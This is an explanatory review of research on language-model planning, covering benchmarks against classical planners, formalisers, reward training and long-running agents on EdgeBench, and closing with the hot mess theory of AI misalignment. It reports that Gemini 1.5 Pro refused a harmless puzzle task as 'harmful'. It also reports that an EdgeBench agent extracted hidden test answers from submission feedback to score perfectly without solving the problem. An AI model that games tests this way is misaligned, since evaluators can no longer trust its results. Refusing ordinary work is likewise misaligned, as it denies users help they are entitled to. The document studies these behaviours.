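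Researchers usually write classical planning problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file contains the rules for the actions, and a problem file contains the objects, initial state and goal of one instance. According to *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026), classical planning assumes that nothing changes unless the agent acts, that actions have predictable results and that the agent can see the whole state.

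Under these assumptions, a validation program can check a plan in one pass by applying the formula at each step. Finding a plan is much harder because the number of states grows quickly as objects are added. With one truck, 20 places and ten packages, the truck can be at any of the places, and each package can be at any of them or on the truck. That makes 20 × 21¹⁰ states, or about 330 trillion, and an eleventh package multiplies the number by 21. Classical planners are programs that search these states, using rough estimates of the distance to the goal to decide where to look first.

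A valid plan can still be wasteful. In an example from PlanBench, GPT-4 had to put an orange block on a red one. It correctly moved a yellow block out of the way, but it also unnecessarily took the red block off the blue one beneath it, so its plan took six steps instead of four. This plan would be acceptable in satisficing planning, which allows any valid plan, but not in optimal planning, which requires the most efficient one.

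### Small block problems, 2022 to 2024

PlanBench began with two domains, deliveries and Blocksworld. In Blocksworld, an arm moves one block at a time to build towers. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) describes two years of slow progress on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. The best of ten models without reasoning training, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of them. None of the ten reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the usual names with misleading words. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to attempt it, describing an answer as harmful.

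The unfamiliar words were probably only part of the difficulty. When the prompt included a key for translating them back into the ordinary names, GPT-4 solved only about 10% of the problems, compared with about a third when the problems used the ordinary names. Language models are usually good at translation, so a model that could plan in Blocksworld should have gained much more from the key.

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the Mystery versions and 37.3% of the versions with random strings as names. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports a similar drop in the delivery domain, from 94% to 52%. Larger problems reduced o1-preview's success even more than new names did. With ordinary names but 6 to 20 blocks and plans of at least 20 steps, it solved only 23.6% of 110 problems, mostly those that needed fewer than 28 steps.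 o1-preview seemed to have a limit on its reasoning tokens, which may have lowered its success on long problems.

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati also made 100 problems impossible by adding a contradictory goal. o1-preview recognised 27% of them as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54%. When the names were random strings, it wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 original problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each. Running o1-preview cost $42 per 100 problems.

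### 360 new tasks without tools

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses much harder tests, with 45 newly generated tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench's standard problems. Each language model received the PDDL files, solved examples from two other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it couldn't run a planner. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task. The strongest of them, Scorpion Maidu, had won the competition's satisficing track. The current version of the paper also covers Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model.

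| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (rebuilding towers) | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches to children, some with allergies) | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting a floor with robots) | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (taking passengers to their floors in a lift) | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
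| Rovers (collecting samples and sending data) | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| Total out of 360 | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

OpenAI's GPT series improved steeply. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks. GPT-4.1 solved 20, but it solved none when the researchers replaced the names with random strings. GPT-5 solved 205, one more than LAMA, an older planner that researchers often use as a baseline.

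Gemini 3.1 Pro performed roughly as well as good planners. Its lead over Scorpion Maidu is small and depends on the choice of domains. Without Childsnack and Spanner, Scorpion Maidu leads by 181 to 156. Someone who picked the best of the three classical planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks. Each task was attempted only once, so chance also affects the scores. Gemini solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with ordinary ones, probably by chance, since random names are unlikely to help.

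The two domains in which the models did best have repetitive action patterns, according to Corrêa and colleagues, so a short routine may solve much of them. In Sokoban, the agent can push a box but not pull it, so one push into a corner can make the task unsolvable. The models did much worse than the planners there and in Rovers. But difficult choices don't explain every failure. In Miconic, fetching the passengers one at a time always works, yet Gemini failed on nine tasks that all three planners solved. The longest plan that LAMA found in this domain has 1,438 steps, so the model may have made a mistake somewhere in a very long answer.

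Even so, the models can keep a plan consistent over many steps. Several of their valid plans have more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 has 1,729. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from the bottom up. This strategy solves any Blocksworld problem without comparing alternatives. A long valid plan is therefore evidence that a model can carefully track the state of the problem, which planning requires, but not necessarily that it searched.

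#### Recognising a disguised problem

When random names replaced the original ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 6% fewer tasks, GPT-5 26% fewer and DeepSeek-R1 41% fewer. In its reasoning, Gemini often identified the domain from the structure of the rules, such as a grid on which an agent pushes things, and this may have helped it cope with the change. It did this consistently for Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, and never for the other four domains. A model that recognises Sokoban can use whatever its training text contained about the game, so replacing the names doesn't entirely remove the influence of memory.

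Whether Gemini recognised a domain seems to have made little difference. It solved seven fewer tasks in the four domains it recognised (97 instead of 104) and seven fewer in the four it didn't (134 instead of 141). Recall of familiar words can't explain these scores, and the scores in the four unrecognised domains can't come from recall of the domain either. The result is hard to reconcile with Kambhampati's account of approximate retrieval, unless a model can retrieve a method from the structure of a problem alone. But it doesn't favour the prediction view over the outcome-training view, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 are both reasoning models.

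Gemini used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks than on the originals, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. The classical planners ran on one processor core and often finished within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory.

### Finding the shortest plan

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and they think classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan has to be the shortest possible. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports results for Gemini 3 Pro that seem to contradict this, at least in Blocksworld. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, who wrote the paper, work at Google DeepMind, which makes the model.

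They chose problems whose shortest plan has a known length. Some of the blocks are goal blocks, which have to end up in one new tower, and each starts in a different tower. If d(b) blocks lie on top of goal block b, and there are n goal blocks, the shortest plan takes

C = Σ_b 2·d(b) + 2(n − 1)

steps, because picking up a block and putting it down count as two. In one example, seven blocks cover the first goal block and three cover the second. Clearing them takes 14 and 6 steps, and placing one goal block on the other takes 2, for a total of 22.

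Bohnet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro could produce optimal plans for problems with more than 100 goal blocks. LAMA failed or gave increasingly wasteful plans from about 25 goal blocks. A* search, which guarantees the shortest plan if it finishes, solved none of the problems within its 60-second limit, though that is short for such a search.

The paper describes Gemini's optimality as near-perfect, which looks too generous. The model solved about 58% of the problems in this series but only 21% optimally, so most of its valid plans were longer than necessary. When the researchers put two goal blocks in each starting tower, it solved as many problems but only 10% optimally, and its valid plans were typically 25 to 35% too long. In these towers, clearing one goal block can affect the other, and clearing each in turn no longer gives the shortest plan.

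That simple method also explains how a language model could beat A* here. A* uses no specific information about towers and has to search through an enormous number of move orders, while anyone who notices that the towers are independent can write down the shortest plan directly. Gemini's reasoning grew in proportion to the plan, at about 47 tokens per step. This is consistent with carrying out a known procedure one step at a time, since a search through many alternatives would probably need more tokens per step as the problems grew.

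Bohnet and colleagues also disguised the problems more thoroughly than by renaming, rewriting the blocks as points in a network and the moves as rules for attaching and detaching them. Gemini still found optimal plans, but it began to fail intermittently at about 90 goal blocks and failed consistently beyond 150. So the procedure carried over to a new description but became somewhat less reliable.

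### Leaving the search to a solver

Instead of planning itself, a language model can act as a formaliser, translating a request into PDDL and passing the files to a classical planner. In *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024), GPT-4o solved 33 of 100 Blocksworld problems directly and 60 as a formaliser. With obfuscated names, it solved 0 directly and 70 as a formaliser. A formaliser can copy an unfamiliar name into a file without understanding it, which may be why obfuscation didn't lower its score. The advantage didn't extend to o3-mini, an early reasoning model that was already a strong planner.

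Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Planners do not Scale, but do Formalizers?*, tested how both approaches perform as problems get larger. They described 200 Blocksworld problems with 5 to 100 blocks in plain English and gave them to Gemini 3 Flash and two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters. By 30 blocks, no model's own plans worked more than 20% of the time. As a formaliser, with the domain file supplied, Gemini 3 Flash scored 100% at every size. Qwen2.5-Coder stayed above 70% up to 80 blocks, then fell to 30% at 100. Translating the description one sentence at a time brought it back to 100%.

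A problem with 100 blocks can have about 10¹⁶⁵ states, but its description needs only a few hundred short statements. The formaliser handles only the statements and leaves the states to the solver. This advantage shrinks when the description is compact. "A stack of n blocks, all odd, in increasing order" is one line of English, but the problem file must state the position of every block. The formalisers did badly on such descriptions, and the direct planners solved almost none. Jiang and colleagues then asked the models to write a Python program that generates the file, which brought Gemini 3 Flash back to 100%.

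A formaliser could be scored as successful even if no plan was found. The solver often crashed on the larger problems, so Jiang and colleagues counted a problem file as a success if it matched the correct file. They reasoned that a correct file for a solvable problem implies a valid plan. Such a file does imply that a plan exists, but it doesn't provide the plan itself, whereas the direct planners had to produce every step.

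### Whether the results conflict

Jiang and colleagues conclude that language models don't scale as planners, while Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the best ones now rival planning programs. The two groups tested different models and used different prompts. Jiang and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller relative of the Pro models, and open models that are weaker still. They described the initial state and goal in English, while Corrêa and colleagues supplied PDDL for the whole problem, solved examples and a list of mistakes to avoid.

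The number of blocks alone can't explain the difference. Gemini 3 Pro solved some of Bohnet and colleagues' problems with 100 goal blocks, which contain at least 500 blocks in total, while Gemini 3 Flash mostly failed with 30 blocks. Part of the gap may come from the goals, because Jiang and colleagues asked for random arrangements of all the blocks, while most of the blocks in Bohnet and colleagues' problems only had to be moved out of the way or could be ignored. An experiment that gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash the same prompts and problems would show how much each factor matters.

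For now, the general claim that language models fail as planners beyond about 30 blocks looks wrong for the strongest models. The more modest claim, that a given model can formalise larger problems than it can solve, could still be true, because Corrêa and colleagues didn't test formalisers. But a formaliser needs a solver that can handle the problem. In Corrêa and colleagues' Blocksworld tasks, the classical planners had perfect PDDL files and still solved at most 29 of 45, so a flawless translator connected to any one of them would have solved fewer than the 34 that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved alone. For problems of that size, direct planning can be the better choice, though it uses far more computing.

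### Missing facts and missing rules

All these problems give the model every fact it needs, which real requests rarely do. In 100 problems from *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a model had to fetch a coin from one of nine rooms. It knew which room held the coin but not how the rooms connected. A cautious agent planned only as far as it had seen, while a committed agent guessed the rest of the map and planned all the way to the coin. If a move failed, the committed agent planned again from where it stood.

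The three models, including Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded about equally often with either strategy. Without information about the layout, the committed agents made many more failed attempts than the cautious agents and saved few calls to the model. When the prompt included statistics, such as that room 3 lies west of room 8 in 83% of maps, the committed agents needed about 40% fewer calls than the cautious agents. The models could therefore use uncertain information to plan further ahead.

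But Huang and colleagues found that models used the statistics crudely, treating them almost as facts. If a route depends on three independent connections that each exist 83% of the time, the whole route exists only 57% of the time. A planner that handled uncertainty well would weigh that risk against the effort of exploring first. Ordinary PDDL makes this harder for a formaliser because it treats anything the file doesn't state as false and can't express that something is probably true. The statistics in the test were also accurate, so trusting them did less harm than trusting a misleading map would have.

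Other extensions remain mostly untested. Corrêa and colleagues name numeric planning, in which actions change quantities, and temporal planning, in which actions take time and can overlap, as open challenges. A dispatcher rationing fuel between two trucks on the road at the same time faces both. A model's success in Transport, where any valid delivery plan counts, doesn't show whether it could manage her schedule.

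A model may also have to work out the rules. In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) gave models short descriptions that named the available actions but left out their preconditions and effects. The models had to infer, for example, that a robot can't lift a ring from a peg while another ring lies on top of it. The test had 106 problems from four domains, with plans of 2 to 557 steps. Models that planned directly solved up to 74.5%, while earlier formalising methods, which the researchers adapted for the test, reached 45.3%. Formalising did better than direct planning in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, where the researchers supplied the domain file. If a formaliser writes a wrong rule, the solver will follow it and produce a plan that doesn't work.

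The paper's own system, PDDLCoder, solved 89.6%. In each of up to 50 rounds, a model writes the files, checks them, runs the planner, asks a second model to criticise the plan, and corrects the rules. Like LLM-Modulo, PDDLCoder gets much of its reliability from this kind of loop, and the direct planners had no comparable help.

The direct planners' 74.5% is some evidence that models can plan under rules nobody has spelled out for them, but weaker evidence that they can plan for new kinds of problem. Three of the four domains (the Tower of Hanoi, a lift and a satellite) are long-standing tests that were probably in the models' training text. Laule and colleagues invented the fourth, in which a robot sorts coloured rings onto pegs, and to their knowledge nobody had published it before. It still has much in common with the Tower of Hanoi, where the player also moves rings between pegs and can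 take only the top one.

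## Whether model size or reward training produces the gains

Within a few generations, OpenAI's models went from solving none of Corrêa and colleagues' planning tasks to solving more than half of them, but this doesn't show what caused the improvement. GPT-5 differs from GPT-3.5 in its size, its training data, its reward training and the amount of working it writes before it answers. Companies usually increase several of these together, so comparing the planning scores or time horizons of successive models can't separate their effects. Failures are also hard to explain, because a model may have lacked the right training examples, learned a poor method from good ones, or had an ability that didn't show in a single attempt.

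To find causes, researchers have to change one factor and hold the others as steady as they can.

### Shortest routes on invented maps

In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch to find shortest routes on invented maps, each a grid of places with some connections blocked. In pretraining, the model predicted random walks on every map, including the test maps, and so learned which places are next to each other. In supervised fine-tuning, it predicted shortest routes on a single map of 2,000 places. The prompt gives a start and a destination, and the model answers in compass directions without writing out any working. An answer counts as correct only if the whole route is as short as possible.

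The model then had to find routes on three maps whose shortest routes were not in the fine-tuning data, so it can't have recalled them. It succeeded about 94% of the time, even when fine-tuning used only a fraction of the possible examples. Tong and colleagues suggest that it learned a reusable rule, such as moving to a neighbouring place in the direction of the destination. Such a rule resembles the delivery habit more than a search, so the result shows that the model applied a method to new maps but doesn't show that it compared alternative routes.

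The model did much worse on routes longer than any in its fine-tuning data. To find out why, Tong and colleagues split each long route into two parts of familiar length and tested the parts separately:

| Result | Routes of 21 to 30 steps | Routes of 31 to 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole route correct | 77% | 53% |
| Both parts correct when tested separately | 85% | 80% |
| Whole route correct, where both parts were correct | 81% | 59% |

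Any part of a shortest route is also a shortest route, so a model that could find two parts of a route and join them would solve about 80% of the longest routes. The model tested solved 53%. Most of the decline came from applying the same method many more times in a row, rather than from harder stretches within the longer routes.

The choice of training data had a large effect on transfer to new maps. With a small, fixed number of examples, the model succeeded 94% of the time when every example had a different pair of start and destination, and 82% when there were fewer pairs with 32 solutions each. The examples also had to include a large share of the places on the training map, and pairing each place with more destinations couldn't make up for leaving too many out. Tong and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics. About 1,000 examples covering many combinations of operations raised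 Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 70% to 82% on one category of problems, while ten solutions each to fewer problems raised it only to 72%.

The model needed longer examples to handle longer routes. Success on 30-step routes rose to nearly 90% when routes of 32 or 34 steps made up about 1% of the training data. Routes of 22 or 24 steps helped little, even at 12% of the data, and routes of 80 steps made the results worse. Adding slightly longer routes requires little extra data, but a 30-step route then no longer tests whether the model can go beyond the lengths in its training data.

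Tong and colleagues applied reward training to partly fine-tuned models, giving a reward of 1 for a shortest route and 0 for anything else. The resulting models never beat the best supervised model on new maps or longer routes, and they made similar mistakes. The benefit of reward training was that its results stayed steady, whereas supervised fine-tuning soon overfitted when it went over the same data repeatedly.

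This evidence against reward training applies to a narrow case. A simple program can compute shortest routes, so the supervised model could train on a perfect answer to every problem. Tong and colleagues say that reward training should help more when good answers are hard to produce but easy to check, as in many mathematics and coding problems. Their reward training also used the same short routes as the supervised training, so there were no successes on long routes to reinforce.

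Using extra computing when the model answers, by generating ten routes and keeping the shortest, improved the results, but success still fell sharply as routes got longer. The best of ten routes from the reward-trained model was only about as good as a single route from the supervised model, possibly because reward training had made the ten attempts more alike.

Tong and colleagues didn't vary the size of their models or let them write out their working. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* describes a related experiment in which transformers did learn from written working. With the same number of training tokens, models trained on longer solutions that included backtracking did better on unseen graphs than models trained on the most efficient solutions. Length alone doesn't explain the benefit, because adding arbitrary repetition to the working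 didn't help and could make the results worse.

### How small errors add up

In a 2023 debate about whether language models need sensory grounding to understand, the computer scientist Yann LeCun showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Autoregressive models write one token at a time. LeCun argued that each token has some chance of making the answer wrong, so a long enough answer will almost certainly be wrong. If each step is correct with probability p, errors are independent and the model never corrects one, it gets all t steps right with probability pᵗ.

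Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the same assumptions to reach a more optimistic conclusion. The number of steps a model can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

With a success rate s of 0.5 and 99% accuracy per step, the achievable task length H is 0.693/0.01005, or about 69 steps. With 99.9% accuracy, it is about 693. A gain of less than one percentage point therefore makes the task ten times longer, and halving a small error rate roughly doubles the achievable length. Progress on short questions can appear to slow while the length of the tasks a model can complete keeps growing exponentially.

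The formula is only a rough guide to real tasks. It implies that a model's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, but METR found about a fifth. One possible reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

#### Following a plan that someone else supplies

A model can fail a long task because it chose a bad plan or because it made a mistake while carrying out a good one. Sinha and colleagues removed the need to plan. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is 42 and "chair" is −17, the total after those two words is 25.

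One study compared Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, telling them to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

Larger models lasted considerably longer, even though the task required no planning or outside knowledge. Comparing models within a family gives better evidence about size than comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-5, because models in the same family have more in common. However, developers may still train small and large models differently, and each family provided at most four sizes. Larger models may contain several internal circuits for the same calculation, which could reduce errors, but Sinha and colleagues didn't get the same improvement by combining several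 answers from a smaller model.

These results also affect how we should interpret failures on long puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues argued in 2025 that reasoning models give an illusion of thinking, because they fail as a puzzle gets longer. Sinha and colleagues reply that the models follow the correct plan for many steps before making a mistake. This is a good reason not to count every failure on a long puzzle as a planning failure. However, adding numbers from a list doesn't require choosing between plans, so success at it doesn't show that a model can plan.

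#### A model's own mistakes

The models' accuracy also fell from turn to turn, contrary to the formula's assumption. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. When they made every earlier answer correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so the length of the text was part of the problem. The more wrong answers they inserted, the further accuracy at turn 100 fell, an effect they call self-conditioning.

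Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but made more mistakes when it contained errors. Pretraining may explain this, since a likely continuation of a record full of wrong answers is another wrong answer. Because one mistake made the next more likely, LeCun's assumption of independent errors was too favourable to these models.

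Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reward training may have made them less likely to continue patterns in the text. But the software also removed their earlier working from the record, and their new working didn't refer back to earlier answers. Removing earlier turns also helped models without reasoning, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to reward training.

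Written working also let models do much more in a single turn. Without it, even the largest models could reliably add no more than about six numbers. Asking the same models to reason step by step raised the limit substantially, which is fairly direct evidence that more computation at the time of use helps. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, managed more than 100 additions. At a success rate of at least 80%, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If the errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about one mistake in every 9,750 additions.

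LeCun is therefore right about what happens when errors accumulate without correction, but his argument doesn't establish a fixed limit on language models. The error rate can fall, and a model that writes out its working can check a step and redo it. Sinha and colleagues counted any mistake as a failure, so they didn't measure how much such corrections help.

### Whether reward training adds ability

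If reward training makes a model more successful, it may have taught the model something new or made it use an existing ability more often. To separate these explanations, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models from before and after reward training many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

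1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For example, a model with a 1% chance per attempt has a 72% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts.

With one attempt per problem, the reward-trained models did better than their base models in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its reward-trained version. In another experiment, reward training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

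Reward training can raise a model's average single-attempt score while reducing the number of problems it can solve over many attempts. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two delivery problems on any attempt. Reward training raises the chance to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, so the average single-attempt score rises from 2% to 45%. But with 256 attempts on each, the base model has a better than 99% chance of solving either problem, while the trained model solves only one.

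Yue and colleagues found that the base model could also solve nearly all the AIME 2024 competition problems that the trained model solved. The base model also gave the trained model's solutions a fairly high probability, though the researchers checked this on only two problems. They conclude that current reward training makes good solutions more frequent without creating new kinds of reasoning. The six training algorithms they compared gave similar results, so the choice of algorithm doesn't seem to explain the finding.

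#### What success within k attempts measures

Pass@k measures whether a model can produce a correct answer within k attempts, not whether it can recognise that answer. A dispatcher with 128 delivery schedules, one of which works, still needs a way to find it. The base model's wider range of answers could be useful if there is a reliable checker, but otherwise the reward-trained model's higher single-attempt success matters much more.

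A model can also reach a correct answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have about a 23% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the written working for some of the hardest problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems and for five of six AIME problems, excluding one unclear case. Luck doesn't explain most of those successes, and lucky guesses rarely pass a full set of coding tests.

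The result also depends on k, the number of attempts. A model that fails in 256 attempts may still have a nonzero probability of finding a solution. The problem is worse for long plans. In Byrnes's example of a 20-step problem, the base model could take every step but would almost never complete all 20. Yue and colleagues tested shorter problems, so we can't infer from their results whether a base model could complete a long plan in a practical number of attempts.

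#### Longer training

Yue and colleagues leave open whether more reward training could extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. Increasing the attempts per training problem from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. They suggest that better exploration or training with many turns of interaction might change the result.

Liu and colleagues argue the opposite in *ProRL* (2025), claiming that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the reasoning boundaries of language models. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for a curriculum, a planned order of training problems, usually from easier to harder.

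Both claims have a plausible mechanism. Suppose a model gets each step of a four-step problem right 5% of the time. It solves the whole problem about six times in a million attempts, so a short run of reward training on such problems alone would have almost nothing to reinforce. It solves two-step versions about once in 400 attempts, which is enough to start learning. If practice on those raises its success rate on each step to 50%, it will solve the four-step problem about 6% of the time, which is often enough to train on that problem too.

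Yue and colleagues' results are good evidence about the training methods they tested, but they don't establish a permanent limit on what reward training can achieve. The strongest evidence against such a limit would be a set of problems that the base model can't solve in thousands of attempts but the trained model solves regularly. It would also help to know whether the new solutions combine familiar steps or contain steps the base model practically never takes.

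Distillation, which trains a model on another model's written solutions, widened the range of problems solved. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts Yue and colleagues tested. This shows that imitation can add abilities when the text contains better reasoning. R1 was both much larger and trained with rewards, so the result doesn't show whether size or reward training produced the gains.

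### Improving during a long run

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, measures how much an agent improves while it works on a task, whereas the experiments so far measure what a model can do after training. Its 134 tasks cover science, software, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games. Agents can work on each task for at least 12 hours, and human experts needed 57 hours on average. An agent can run its own tests at any time. It can also submit its work to a separate program that holds the hidden tests and returns a score or other feedback.

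Zhu and colleagues ran five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, three times on each task. After time t, the average of the best scores so far closely followed the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β),

where S_max is the highest score the curve approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half of that, and β controls how quickly the score rises. Suppose the maximum is 60, an agent reaches 30 after one hour, and β is 0.6. The curve gives 36 points after two hours, 49 after 12 and 52 after 24, so the second 12 hours add only about three points. Claude Opus 4.8 actually averaged 39.0 after two hours and 51.3 after 12.

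The curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the remaining average scores to within about one point. This doesn't prove that the curve describes how agents learn. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39. Scores on single tasks often had long plateaus and sudden jumps, which disappeared only in the average. Zhu and colleagues derive the curve by assuming that each solved part of a task helps to unlock others, and they note that it can fail when a task has strong bottlenecks.

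A best score can also rise without any learning, because more attempts give more chances of a lucky result. In an early version of a task based on the game NetHack, an agent's best score over 311 submissions was 1,501, but its average was 484. On another early task, an agent used feedback from more than 400 submissions to work out the hidden answers and got a perfect score without solving the physics problem. The best submission that didn't use this method scored 0.165 out of 1. Zhu and colleagues revised or removed tasks with such problems, but say they can't rule out all such exploits.

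In a more direct test for learning, Claude Opus 4.8 had 12 hours for each of 17 tasks. In one condition, it worked continuously and kept its files and feedback. In the other, it made six separate two-hour attempts, and only the best result counted. It scored 43.0 with continuous work and 36.1 with separate attempts. The model's weights were the same in both conditions, so training can't explain the difference. Some of the difference may come from repeating early work after each restart, but avoiding that repetition is also part of the value of keeping earlier results. On a different set of 42 tasks, giving the same model a context of one million tokens instead of 200,000 raised its score after 12 hours by 4.4 points.

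Zhu and colleagues also found that newer models improve faster. On 18 tasks where models started with similar scores, the gain over two hours doubled about every three months. Starting from similar scores reduces the effect of prior knowledge, but a comparison of successive commercial models can't show whether size, data or reward training made the newer ones improve faster.

### The gains each factor explains

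The best evidence that model size matters concerns reliability. Larger models carry out a supplied plan for more steps and handle long records better, but Sinha and colleagues didn't test whether these models choose better plans. Training data has a clearer effect on transfer. In Tong and colleagues' experiment, the range of examples determined how well a method carried over to new maps, and slightly longer examples made longer routes possible.

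Reward training makes models succeed more often on the first attempt, which increases their optimisation power in practice even if they could already produce the same solutions occasionally. Researchers still disagree about whether it also lets models find solutions that were previously out of reach. Models can complete many more steps when they write out their working, and some of that gain appears without any change to the weights. Keeping feedback from earlier work also helps, at least for Claude Opus 4.8 on EdgeBench.

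None of these experiments measures how size and reward training work together on unfamiliar planning problems. A direct test would compare base models of several sizes, pretrained on the same data, with and without the same reward training, and would allow every model the same amount of written reasoning. If only the larger models improved with reward training, neither size nor reward training alone would explain the gain.

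## Whether more capable models pursue goals more consistently

A model that succeeds more often has more optimisation power, but its success rate doesn't measure how it fails. It might make a different mistake each time or reach the same wrong outcome every time, and the second would look much more like pursuing a goal. Researchers disagree about which pattern will become more common as models improve.

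### Two expectations about more intelligent systems

Many people who worry about advanced AI expect more capable systems to act more as if they were maximising a single objective. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, calls this supercoherence, meaning behaviour much more coherent than that of any person or human institution. The expectation is plausible because a system that solves new problems through long chains of steps has to keep those steps working toward the same end. For example, a delivery agent fails at its task if it fetches a package and then takes it back to the warehouse.

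Sohl-Dickstein expects more capable models to pursue goals less consistently. He notes that people seem to be the smartest animals, yet they change their goals and undermine their own plans. He also argues that acting only in pursuit of one well-defined goal is an extremely strong constraint on a system, and that it should be harder for more complex systems to satisfy.

He tested this with a small survey. Participants listed 60 machine learning models, organisms, well-known people and organisations. One group ranked them by intelligence and another ranked them by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. Within each category, entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

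Sohl-Dickstein describes the survey as a pilot. Its 14 participants all knew him, and they disagreed widely about coherence. He also notes that people may understand fewer of a crow's actions than a sea anemone's and mistake their own confusion for the crow's incoherence. A reader discussing *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a critique of later work on the same idea, pointed out that the survey question combined whether a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour with whether the entity undermines itself. Unlike a thermostat, which has one simple goal, Google has a great many, but that doesn't mean it undermines itself.

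Even if Sohl-Dickstein is right about coherence, optimisation power could still grow. He suggests that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability rises from 10 to 100 while that fraction falls from 80% to 30%, effective capability rises from 8 to 30. Jakub, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, thinks it is more useful to ask how much influence a system has on its environment than how coherent it is.

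### Separating consistent from inconsistent errors

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinions with measurements. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its separate results differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

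error-incoherence = (sum of variances over all questions) / (sum of errors over all questions).

A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a value near 1 means almost all of its error comes from inconsistency.

Suppose software applies ten checks to each delivery plan and records 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. For a check that a model passes with probability p, the average squared distance from a perfect score of 1 is 1 − p. The bias part is (1 − p)² and the variance part is p(1 − p), which add up to 1 − p. Averaged over the ten checks, three models might compare as follows:

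| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes the same five checks and fails the other five | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| Passes each check half the time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Passes each check 90% of the time | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The first two models fail equally often, but only the first fails predictably. The third has the highest error-incoherence even though it has the lowest error and less variance than the second.

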